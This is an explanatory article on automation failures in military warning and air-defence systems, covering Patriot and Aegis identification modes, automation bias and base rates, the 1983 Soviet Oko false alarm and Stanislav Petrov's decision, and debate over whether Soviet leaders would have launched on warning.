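# Automation Failures in Military Decisions, from the 1983 Soviet Missile Alarm to the 2003 Iraq War and After

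## What do machines decide in warning and air defence, and what is left to people?

An automation failure in a military decision is a dangerous outcome that occurs when a machine used to detect or fire at attackers gives a wrong output, gives none when it should, or gives a correct one that people misread or misuse. Early-warning systems use satellites, radars and computers to detect a missile attack soon after launch. They raise the alarm, and officers and political leaders decide what to do. Air-defence systems track aircraft and missiles over a smaller area and can also shoot at them, in some settings without an order. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch that had not happened, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American air-defence crews shot down one British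 and one American aircraft, killing three airmen.

The Soviet alarm was a false output, meaning that the machine reported something untrue. Most false outputs are false alarms, which report a threat that is not there, but a computer that labels an enemy bomber as friendly also produces a false output. A missing output occurs when the machine gives no warning, or does not fire, when it should. The result is a miss, a failure to report or act on a real threat. People can also misuse correct output, which is harder to spot afterwards because the equipment worked. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, reported the aircraft descending while the ship's combat system correctly showed it climbing. One disaster can involve more than one of these faults, because a false output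 usually does harm only when somebody acts on it or fails to stop it.

### One contact, from echo to missile

Patriot, the U.S. Army's truck-mounted air and missile defence system, and Aegis, the U.S. Navy's shipboard combat system of radar, computers and missiles, work in much the same order. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes a Patriot battery as having one radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control shelter, the only part staffed during the air battle. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, found three soldiers inside: an officer who typically decides whether to fire, an assistant and a communications operator. The officers they watched were lieutenants, and in one case the assistant was a private.

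The radar antenna of such an air-defence battery faces one way while its electronics steer the beam through a set volume of sky. People choose where the antenna points and when it transmits, and software decides which echoes count as objects.

The computer then links successive echoes into a track, which records an object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. The crew sees each track as a symbol on a screen and cannot see an object that has no track. Kahn and colleagues explain that Aegis crews can switch on a rule that deletes tracks matching a preset description of clutter, such as weather. This keeps the screen readable, but a badly written rule could delete an aircraft's track.

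The system then classifies the track by type of object, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Patriot's computer does this by comparing the object's flight profile and other characteristics with criteria that engineers wrote into the software long before the battle. A crew member can question or disbelieve the result, but the categories are predefined.

The radar also sends out an IFF (identification friend or foe) challenge, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists five modes of IFF, including Mode 1, an unencrypted code, and Mode 4, an encrypted one. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because its transponder may have lost power or the missile battery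 may lack the codes for the mode the aircraft is using. People can load codes, repeat the challenge or try to identify the aircraft some other way. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warned that the IFF equipment might be faulty and advised getting as many aircraft as possible onto the contact. If time ran short and no correct reply came, the crew had to assume the aircraft was hostile.

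Threat assessment assigns each track an identity. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army field manual, lists three: unknown, friendly and hostile. In manual identification mode, an operator assigns the identity based on the track's position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions. In automatic identification mode, the computer assigns it from the same evidence. In both modes, the computer ranks the targets for attack. According to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, people bring information and context to these steps that the radar lacks. This might be the day's flight plans, a call from headquarters, or the knowledge that the enemy has no missile of the kind shown on the screen. People also apply the rules of engagement, the orders that set when forces may fire.

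The last step is the engagement, which means firing at a track. The computer sends the launch command, the radar picks up the missile in flight, and together they steer it to the target. An operator can still abort the missile after launch.

### Semi-automatic and automatic modes

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Military writers describe an operator who must approve each action as "in the loop", and one who supervises and can intervene as "on the loop". Aegis has close equivalents of both modes, and Kahn and colleagues judge that the two systems function very similarly. The Army and the Navy differ mainly in how far they have taught crews to rely on the systems.

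The engagement mode is set separately from the identification mode, so a crew in semi-automatic mode can press the firing switch themselves while relying on a label that the computer alone assigned. The launchers also have their own status, and the assistant has to switch them from "standby" to "operate" before they can fire. Hawley points out that when the battery is in automatic mode and the launchers are on standby, bringing a launcher to readiness amounts to an order to fire at any track that the system already treats as a target.

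Patriot has an automatic mode because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to work through each step. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and ambiguous and misidentification is more likely. Hawley objects that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence its logic while it runs. He does not want it removed, because he thinks it is necessary against a large salvo of missiles.

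### Why a good detector can be wrong half the time

Classification software needs a threshold for how closely a track must resemble a missile before it is labelled as one. A jet descending towards its base can look like a missile diving at a radar. Strict criteria will miss an unusual missile, while looser criteria will catch it but cause more false alarms by labelling more jets as missiles. Reducing both errors requires better evidence, such as data from another sensor or a longer observation.

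Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions, were broad in 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence, they were based on the many missile models available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

There can be good reasons to set a low threshold for firing. Graves and colleagues call the loss of a friendly aircrew a terrible tragedy, but one that pales beside a weapon of mass destruction reaching troops or a city. If, to use an invented figure, letting a missile through does 100 times as much harm as a mistaken shot, then firing has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that the track is hostile exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. This threshold depends on how the two harms compare, and a chemical warhead hitting a city does far more harm than a crude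 rocket falling in the desert. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting a few more seconds, which a crew sometimes has time to do.

The chance that a given alarm is right depends on the base rate, meaning how common threats are among the objects in view. Take an invented detector that catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless objects, and suppose that 1,000 harmless objects fly past for every threat. Among 100 threats and 100,000 harmless objects, it raises 99 correct alarms and 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

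99 ÷ (99 + 100) ≈ 0.497

or about half. The figure moves a long way without any change to the detector. At ten harmless objects per threat, 99 correct alarms come with a single false one, and an alarm is right 99% of the time. At 4,000 per threat, the 99 correct alarms come with 400 false ones, and an alarm is right about one time in five.

The ratio of 4,000 to 1 comes from the war in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The one-in-five figure does not describe that war, because it is based on invented error rates. The board argued that with some 60 Patriot fire units deployed, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even a very improbable fault could end in fratricide, the military term for an attack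 on one's own or allied forces. It described Patriot's operating rules as largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks. Such attacks are much closer to the ten-to-one case.

Nuclear early warning is more lopsided still. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every alarm of one has been false.

A second detector adds nothing if it works from the same faulty track as the first, but it helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent. Two independent detectors like the invented one would both flag the same harmless object only once in a million times, so with 1,000 harmless objects per threat, a joint alarm would be right 99.9% of the time.

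### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

Across all objects, not only those that trigger alarms, the invented detector is also right 99.9% of the time in the 1,000-to-1 case. Operators see that record shift after shift, but it is a poor guide to whether a given alarm is real, because the odds of that are even. Training may strengthen the wrong impression. The simulated air battles that Graves and colleagues observed lasted 20 to 45 minutes each, with three or four a day, and a scenario full of attackers has a far higher base rate of real threats than a quiet night.

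Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) defines the bias as unwarranted over-reliance. The word "unwarranted" matters because relying on a machine that is usually right is often sensible. Patriot crews had little means of telling when their reliance was unwarranted. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks, but operator training did not include this information.

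Even a sceptical operator has trouble supervising an automated system. Automation leaves less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to monitor, and staying alert through long uneventful stretches is tiring. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the job to researchers in 2004 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Checks that almost never find anything come to seem pointless. The operator also gets less practice at the manual task, and so is slower to notice when something is odd and to take over.

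Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode. He gave the Army a similar warning in 1992 and seems to believe that events proved him right. Experimenters have since tested the underlying claim about human trust more directly. Hawley also describes the opposite error, in which operators who trust the machine too little insist on handling a mass missile attack themselves and may be unable to keep up with the incoming missiles.

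## What did the Soviet warning system report on 26 September 1983, and why did Petrov disbelieve it?

Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983, an alarm sounded in a bunker at Serpukhov-15, a closed military site south of Moscow where Soviet air-defence troops received data from early-warning satellites. A computer had registered a missile launch from the United States, and within minutes it registered four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told the command centre above his that the alarm was false.

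Hardly any Soviet documents on nuclear accidents have come to light, so most of the information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, as Podvig explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025). Petrov's story comes from interviews he gave years later. The other main witness is Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, a retired commander of the Soviet missile-defence troops. He was the first to mention the incident in public, in 1993, according to PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian account. Even the findings of the official inquiry, as Podvig gives them, come from Votintsev's account of what the commission concluded.

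### The night at Serpukhov-15

Petrov knew the satellite warning system, called Oko ("eye"), better than most watch officers would have. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time adjusting the system's software and also worked regular 12-hour shifts in the bunker. The military had formally accepted Oko for service in December 1982, before it was fully ready.

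The false alarm came at a dangerous time. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. NATO was preparing an autumn exercise, Able Archer 83, that centred on the use of tactical nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders worried that it was a cover for an invasion.

The computer first registered one launch. In Podvig's reconstruction, it registered several a few minutes later, which corresponded to a "missile attack" warning. According to Shuster's *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (2017), Petrov said in a 2015 interview that the satellites had reported the missiles "with the highest degree of certainty". Such a grade can measure how well a signal matches the programmers' description of a launch, so it can be high even when the signal comes from a light source they never considered.

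The Sun Journal, an American newspaper, reported that 80 technicians and 40 officers were in the room. They jumped up and looked towards Petrov's post on a mezzanine, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down and get back to work. He recalled that his legs felt like cotton.

The crew tested the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the operators who checked the satellite's pictures could not see a launch. Petrov then reported a false alarm. In a TASS interview quoted by the PIR Center, he said that he rang his superiors two minutes later. He may have been counting from the last alarm. If he was counting from the first, he may have rung before the later launches appeared, although he often gave the small number of launches as his reason for disbelieving the warning.

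Accounts also differ on whether Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he decided not to report the launches, in breach of his instructions, and Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that he refused to pass the alert on. Podvig concludes that the computer had already sent it automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army, one level up, and apparently through the whole chain to the General Staff. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, had earlier thought this possible, because Petrov's account suggested that the General Staff was ringing him for more information. According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on GlobalSecurity.org, the satellite data reached the early-warning command post, but the system as a whole never issued a warning to the centres it was supposed to notify.

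In both of these versions, the data reached at least one level above Petrov. He could withhold only his own confirmation, which may be all he meant when he told the BBC that nobody would have objected if he had sent his report up. It is also unclear whether he broke the rules. Forden and colleagues write that his centre was responsible for validating satellite warnings, while the PIR Center holds that a duty officer had only to report an alarm and leave the analysis to the main centre, which could compare other sensors. Podvig thinks the computer may have sent some alarms up at once and the lower centres followed with an evaluation, in which case Petrov followed the procedure.

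### How the satellites looked for missiles

Each Oko satellite carried an infrared telescope, with a mirror about 50 cm across, to detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust plume. The sensors could distinguish a plume from the blackness of space but not from the surface of the Earth, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). A satellite therefore had to look across an American missile field at a grazing angle, past the edge of the planet, rather than straight down, so that a climbing missile would have dark sky behind it.

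The designers obtained this view with a long, narrow orbit tilted at 63 degrees to the equator. Each satellite's altitude ranged from about 600 km to about 39,700 km. Satellites move slowest at the highest point of their orbit, so each one spent longest near that point, which lay over northern Europe once a day. A circuit took 718 minutes, half the time that the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars, so the satellite returned to the same view of the United States every day. Forden and colleagues put the lowest point at 1,200 km and the highest at 32,000 km, but an orbit of that size would take less than ten hours, and they also give the period as 12 hours. Podvig's altitudes, given above, are therefore better.

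A satellite could see a missile's plume against space only when the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's engine burned out. Each satellite met this condition for about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four. The full design had nine satellites, of which seven were working in September 1983.

The grazing view also reduced false alarms from reflected sunlight. Clouds and snow reflect so much sunlight that a sensor looking straight down can register a bright patch as a plume. Light from near the edge of the Earth's disc crosses a long stretch of the lower atmosphere, where water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb some infrared wavelengths. Forden and colleagues believe that the designers fitted a filter that passed only such wavelengths, at about 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. A missile's exhaust is mostly hot water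 vapour and carbon dioxide, so it shines most strongly in the same narrow bands. The filter let the plume's light through, while the air removed most of the reflected sunlight. But the air also hid the missile until it had climbed to 10–15 km at the shorter wavelength, or 30–40 km at the longer. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of a missile's flight in exchange for fewer false alarms. Patriot's engineers faced the same trade between misses and false alarms when they set their classification criteria.

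The satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground, where computers at Serpukhov-15 identified launches. The designers were particularly proud that computers rather than people made this assessment, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022). American satellites did much of this work on board. A digital filter removed the slowly varying part of the background, and the satellite sent down only the signals above a set threshold, including false ones. Comparing each spot's brightness with its brightness ten seconds before and after then removed false signals, because a missile usually moves on in that time and a sunlit cloud hardly does. Forden and colleagues note that the Soviet system could in principle have used a similar digital filter, but they do not say whether it did. As an auxiliary channel, several smaller telescopes probably gave the Soviet operators a wide-angle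 picture in visible and infrared light.

### How sunlight could pass for five launches

The satellite on watch that night, Cosmos 1382, was nearing the top of its orbit. Northern Europe was dark below it, and the United States was a thin, sunlit line at the edge of the Earth's disc. Forden and colleagues calculated that when the alarm went off, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field of intercontinental missiles, would have pointed at the sun.

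Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so only a little of it reaches any one observer. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted more like mirrors and sent many times as much light to the sensor. More light reached the sensor from high clouds because they lie above most of the air that would otherwise have absorbed it. The designers had chosen the grazing angle to suppress reflected sunlight, but it put the satellite where it could receive an unusually strong reflection. The computer counted the reflections from successive clouds as separate launches.

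This explanation is a reconstruction, and Forden and colleagues call the presence of high clouds a guess. The inquiry reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions, which broadly agrees with the reconstruction. Petrov gave Shuster the same explanation, saying it was as if a child flashing a vanity mirror had happened to catch the system's eye. The date also fits, because the alarm came near the first autumn equinox after Oko entered service. One semi-official Russian history puts the episode in July 1983, which would not fit the equinox explanation, but the Russian Nuclear Forces Project suspects that the month is wrong.

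On this account, no component broke. The telescope recorded real light, and the software misclassified its source. This would explain why the crew's equipment check found no faults, since a check for broken parts could not detect that working parts had met a situation outside their design. The clean result may have made the alarm look more credible than it was.

### Petrov's reasons

The reason Petrov gave most often was the number of missiles. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. The count of five reported that night was evidence of a false alarm only because he already believed that a real attack would involve far more.

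Petrov's belief that a real attack would involve many more missiles was reasonable, because five could not have destroyed the Soviet ability to strike back and would have invited retaliation while achieving little. But he could not check this assumption about American planning from a bunker, and it did not account for an accidental launch or a small opening strike against command posts. It also worked in his favour only because the sunlight glinting off the clouds happened to produce so few false launches. If the glint had produced hundreds, a possibility Forden raises, the same reasoning would have supported believing the alarm.

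He also thought a surprise attack unlikely, despite the tension between the two countries. This was purely a prior belief, and others in the Soviet command held the opposite one. Someone who expected an American attack that autumn could have found the same warning less surprising.

Petrov had other reasons to distrust Oko, though not all of its problems made a false alarm more likely. According to Podvig's history, only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Eleven of the first 31 were destroyed by an onboard explosive charge that went off if they lost contact with the ground. A satellite that fails in orbit will miss an attack, but its failure is little evidence that a working satellite will report an attack that is not there. The software problems and earlier false alarms were more relevant. Nine months before, radio noise from the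 sun had led two Soviet radar sites to generate warnings. This record gave Petrov grounds to doubt any alarm from the system, but it could not show him whether this one was false.

Petrov was not consistent about whether he distrusted Oko. He told Shuster that he and his colleagues had built the system to rule out false alarms, which suggests that he trusted it. Lieutenant General Vasily Lata, whom the PIR Center consulted in 2020, said that the system was still on trial and outside the control loop, that the duty officers had no experience with it, and that the alarm took them completely by surprise. His account is hard to reconcile with Oko's formal acceptance for service in 1982 and Petrov's own background in its software.

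The blank picture was the best evidence Petrov had, because it concerned the reported launches directly. It was not fully independent of the alarm, since both came from the same satellite, but people rather than the algorithm interpreted it. Its value as evidence depends on how reliably an operator could see a real plume in that picture, and the published accounts give no figure for this. It is also uncertain how Petrov used it. The PIR Center found that in some interviews he said the lack of confirmation from the operators had helped him decide, while in others he said his instructions forbade him to use their information. A film in which he played himself shows him waiting for their answer until the last moment.

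Soviet ground radars could not have shown whether an attack was real in the first minutes after the alarm, because they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon. An intercontinental missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, so even in a real attack they would have detected nothing for the first 10 to 15 minutes. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists among Petrov's reasons for disbelieving the alarm that the radars, which were more reliable, showed nothing unusual. If he rang his superiors within a few minutes, however, the lack of a radar detection was not yet evidence of a false alarm. It became strong evidence later, when any warheads should have come into view and none did.

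A rough calculation shows how these reasons combine. The odds of an attack after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how likely that evidence is in a real attack and divided by how likely it is in a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, against half of all false alarms. Suppose also that the operators would fail to see a real launch one time in five, and would always see nothing in a false alarm. Starting from even odds, the result is

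1 × (0.01 ÷ 0.5) × (0.2 ÷ 1) = 0.004

or one chance in about 250 that the attack was real. Yet Petrov told Shuster that he had put the chances at 50-50. To end at even odds with these figures, he would have had to start at 250 to 1 in favour of an attack. Either the computer's certainty impressed him a good deal more than the usual story allows, or his reasons felt weaker in the bunker than they sounded in interviews afterwards.

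If the 50-50 figure is right, Petrov's beliefs about the missiles were not enough to determine his decision. He also told Shuster that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. He could judge which mistake would be worse, and act on that judgement, without being confident that the alarm was false. A Patriot crew facing a possible chemical warhead has reason to fire even if the probability of a real attack is small. Petrov thought that confirming a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so he had reason to require much more than an even chance that the attack was real before confirming it.

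### Would he have doubted a better machine?

If Oko had run for ten years without a false alarm, Petrov would probably have dismissed its report of five launches less readily, and rightly so, since a good record is a reason to believe the next report. Podvig lists the low reliability of Soviet warning systems among the factors that reduced the danger of nuclear war by mistake. Operators widely regarded the systems as unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals with that in mind.

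Bad warning systems are not necessarily safer. A crew that has learned to ignore alarms may ignore a real one, and a poor system gives its crew many more chances to make a mistake. The risk from false alarms depends on their number multiplied by the share that the crew fails to catch. Suppose a system produces ten false alarms a year and a wary crew catches 99% of them. On average, one gets past the crew every ten years. If engineers cut the false alarms to one a year but the crew, now more trusting, catches only 80%, one gets past every five years. The crew would have to catch more than 90% for the better system to reduce the risk.

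Some of Petrov's reasons would still have applied if the system had been better. Five missiles would still have been too few for a real attack, and the picture would still have been blank. His knowledge of the software might also have helped, because someone who has spent years correcting a program's mistakes knows that it makes them. The designers had aimed for an assessment that did not need human judgement, and an officer who accepted that aim would have had less reason to look at the pictures. Petrov's case alone cannot show how most officers would have behaved.

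### The inquiry, Petrov's career and the repairs

The military took this alarm more seriously than other alarms and set up a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defence. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project mentions the commission's finding about the software and a "stern conversation" between the minister and the system's chief designer. Petrov said he and his colleagues investigated for six months and traced the alarm to the sun's reflection.

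Petrov also believed that the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat. According to Forden and colleagues, he thought they preferred to blame human error rather than admit that the system was flawed and had gone into service too soon. The commission reportedly found that the software was at fault, so its technical conclusion did not blame Petrov, but the investigators could still have criticised his conduct separately.

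Petrov's reason for leaving the service is harder to establish. According to the PIR Center, he gave three explanations in interviews, which could all be true: his wife's poor health, his failure to fill in the log on time, and the search for a scapegoat. The PIR Center itself asserts that the army discharged him for talking about the incident without permission, but cites no document. It also dates the first public mention of the incident to Votintsev's interview in 1993, so it is unclear what Petrov is supposed to have disclosed, or to whom.

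In the same article, Lata contradicts Petrov on a smaller matter. Petrov said that his control post had a red button under a sealed metal cap, with no wires attached to it, but Lata says that there was never any such button at Serpukhov-15. Discrepancies like this are a reason to be careful with the details of Petrov's story, particularly the dramatic ones, but they do not affect its core. Podvig, who doubts that Petrov averted a war, sees no reason to doubt his account of the events. What Soviet leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the alarm is a separate question.

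Soviet engineers later changed the satellites' hardware and software to filter out rare reflections of this kind, though the published accounts do not describe the changes. Because the satellites sent raw data to the ground, designers had a detailed record of how clouds, snow and sunlight appeared in the sensor data over the years, which they could use to improve the system. The American satellites discarded most of that information in orbit.

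The best-documented change is the addition of a second viewing direction. In March 1984 the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546 into a geostationary orbit, in which a satellite stays above one spot on the equator. By May it was over the Atlantic, where it could watch the American missile fields continuously, again at a grazing angle but from a very different direction. A cloud that reflects sunlight straight at one satellite will normally not do so at the other. Forden and colleagues infer that the new satellite was a response to the false alarm. The timing fits, but Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had registered this orbital position in 1981 and had planned to start using it in 1982, so the alarm may have sped up a launch that was already planned.

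Oko's designers had always intended several satellites to watch the same missile fields at once, so that sunlight would not blind them all together. This overlap protects against missing a launch, because one satellite can see what another cannot. It prevents a false alarm only if the software or a person waits for two satellites to agree. The geostationary satellite was as vulnerable to glare as the others, but it was useful as a check because glare affected it at different times.

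## Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war. Three higher command centres and the Soviet leadership stood between him and a launch, and the normal procedure required them to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before firing. He may still have reduced the risk of war, by an amount that depends on whether the leaders would have followed that procedure in the autumn of 1983. Two specialists in nuclear command, Bruce Blair and Pavel Podvig, have given opposite answers to that question.

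As a watch officer, Petrov could not order a retaliatory strike, though popular retellings often suggest he could. Salon's *The "man who saved the world" from nuclear annihilation has died* (2017), for example, describes him as having only minutes to order retaliatory strikes. The claim that he prevented a war is stronger when it rests on what he told his superiors. If he had confirmed the alarm, the leaders might have received a warning endorsed by an officer who knew the system well, with little time to question it.

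### Why Blair thought the leaders would have fired

Bensadoun's *This week in history* quotes Blair, a Princeton scholar of Cold War nuclear strategy, as saying that Soviet leaders who heard of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide "would make a decision to retaliate". Blair said in another interview that the whole Soviet system in 1983 expected an attack and was on "hair-trigger alert". That interview appears in Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, a page on a website honouring Petrov.

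The Soviet leaders were probably frightened. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study (Fischer, 1997), reports that Soviet intelligence went on alert in 1981 to watch for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Yuri Andropov started this programme, known as RYAN, while he was head of the KGB, and by September 1983 he was the Soviet leader and seriously ill. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, recalled that he never met a colleague who believed in an American first strike. His colleagues reported signs of one to Moscow anyway, because they had orders to.

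American policy added to the fear. In March 1983 President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a plan for space weapons that could shoot down missiles. Soviet leaders thought these weapons might let the United States attack without fear of retaliation. NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets within minutes.

Blair (2014) gives another reason why leaders might not have waited. He argues that either side could easily have killed the other's leaders or cut them off from their nuclear forces, so neither could count on retaliating after an attack. A leader who believed this could have taken five missiles for a real attack, because he had most reason to fear a few warheads aimed at command posts. If he waited for them to land, he might have lost the ability to respond. However, the declassified studies Blair cites,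 obtained by the writer Eric Schlosser, concern the vulnerability of American leaders rather than Soviet ones.

Some of this evidence fits Petrov's alarm poorly. The first Pershing II missiles did not reach West Germany until December 1983, after the alarm, and the missiles that Oko reported were in Montana, a flight of 25 to 30 minutes away. Blair's main example of a nervous, accident-prone system was the shooting down of the Korean airliner, but local air-defence commanders almost certainly made that decision, and no local commander could launch a nuclear attack. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB chief of foreign counter-intelligence, thought the danger was that Soviet leaders would decide to attack before the Americans did. A confirmed alarm could have made that decision more tempting without leading to an immediate launch.

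### Was the Soviet Union ready to launch on warning?

The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war assumes a policy of launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. The United States had built its forces for speed. Its Air Force planned for intercontinental missiles that it could launch within minutes (National Security Archive, 2019). According to *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003), Western observers inferred that the Soviet Union had a launch-on-warning policy from its heavy spending on early warning and on multi-warhead missiles in vulnerable silos. Such missiles seemed useful only for a first strike or a launch before the silos were hit.

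Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, thinks they were wrong. In the late 1960s, rival Soviet missile designers fought over strategy in a dispute that became known as the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending that the country absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. Planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it. American missiles in the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force, and Soviet radars could not detect them early enough to give leaders time to decide. The United States gained several more minutes of warning from radars far from its own territory.

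The warning network had gaps that would have mattered a great deal if the Soviet Union had relied on launch on warning. Its radars did not cover approaches from the north and north-west, and its satellites could not see launches from submarine patrol areas. Podvig argues that the military accepted these gaps because it expected enough weapons to survive an attack to retaliate. One Soviet document suggests that planners expected only about 15% of mobile missile launchers to survive, but thought those could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

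In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began moving towards launch under attack, which meant firing its remaining missiles after the first explosions but while the attack was still under way. This required missiles and electronics that could withstand nearby nuclear blasts. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Podvig's research site, writers often use the Russian term for this option, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, to mean launch on warning. The distinction matters because a satellite's false alarm could have been enough to start a war only under launch on warning.

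### From an alarm to a launch order

Podvig reconstructs the Soviet procedure roughly as follows.

1. **The alarm.** The computer reports a possible attack and grades it, for example as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. The satellite crew can reject it, as Petrov did.

2. **Assessment.** The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff evaluate the alarm in turn. Officers at any of them can reject it after comparing it with radar data or intelligence. A serious alarm may reach the General Staff before the lower centres have finished. In a crisis, the General Staff can probably put forces on higher alert without waiting for the political leadership, so a false alarm could already cause harm at this point.

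3. **The conference call.** The General Staff's duty officer contacts the leadership over a secure network. The call probably has to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and it is another chance to reject the alarm. Podvig considers it almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

4. **The preliminary command.** In peacetime, the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command makes it possible to send them one. Leaders could issue it on a suspicion, because it does not itself launch anything.

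5. **The wait.** The General Staff waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A false alarm should end here, when the predicted time of impact passes and nothing explodes.

6. **The launch order.** If there are explosions, the leaders may order retaliation, but they do not have to. They might have treated one missile, or even one nuclear explosion, as an accident.

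Podvig describes leaders using portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases", to send the preliminary command. The suitcases entered service only in 1985, so Andropov would have needed another way to send the command in September 1983. Podvig's account is better evidence of how the Soviet Union designed its command system than of what equipment was working that night.

The most dangerous step short of a launch was the preliminary command. It removed the physical barrier to firing and gave at least one reserve command post authority to launch if its staff detected nuclear explosions and established that they had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. A false alarm could not meet those conditions by itself, but it could leave the forces more exposed to a second accident. Soviet officials discussed making the reserve post's response automatic, an idea often called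 the Dead Hand, but according to Podvig the system never operated that way.

American forces might also have noticed the Soviet preparations. According to the National Security Archive, American commanders looked for signs that Soviet leaders were readying their weapons, and wanted the option of striking first if they found such signs. The first nuclear war plan to combine those of the separate American services, which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included that option. Soviet leaders could then have taken an American response to their alert as confirmation of the original alarm. There is no evidence that the two sides began reacting to each other in this way in September 1983.

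Orders to raise the alert level could also be mistaken. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent a false one to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. All but one centre recognised the error, and that centre put its division on alert.

### How strong is the evidence?

Podvig's evidence for the wait comes mainly from people who knew the system. One was Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. In handwritten notes on a book that Podvig edited, Khromov wrote that leaders could order a launch under attack only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Podvig remembers nothing in the Soviet papers he has studied that contradicts this. He also draws on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich about nuclear command. This evidence is more specific than a general judgement about how nervous the Soviets were, but it consists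 of recollections and later descriptions rather than the orders in force in 1983.

Blair's remarks about Petrov's alarm come from interviews and, as quoted, cite no Soviet document. They are predictions about how leaders would have behaved under pressure. The Soviet government did not publicly rule out launch on warning. According to Carnegie Endowment (2015), neither it nor the later Russian government had explicitly adopted a strategy of retaliating only after an attack.

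The Russian mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could consider using nuclear weapons based on one warning system. Bright Star Sound objects that the leaders might not have followed standard protocol in the unusual conditions of 1983. The mission also had an interest in making Russian nuclear forces look safe, so its statement adds little to Khromov's more detailed account.

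Podvig concedes that the command system technically allowed leaders to launch on warning, because once they had issued the preliminary command they could send the launch order without waiting for explosions. Waiting was a rule that the leaders could have broken. Finding the written procedure would confirm that the rule existed, but not that Andropov and his colleagues would have obeyed it.

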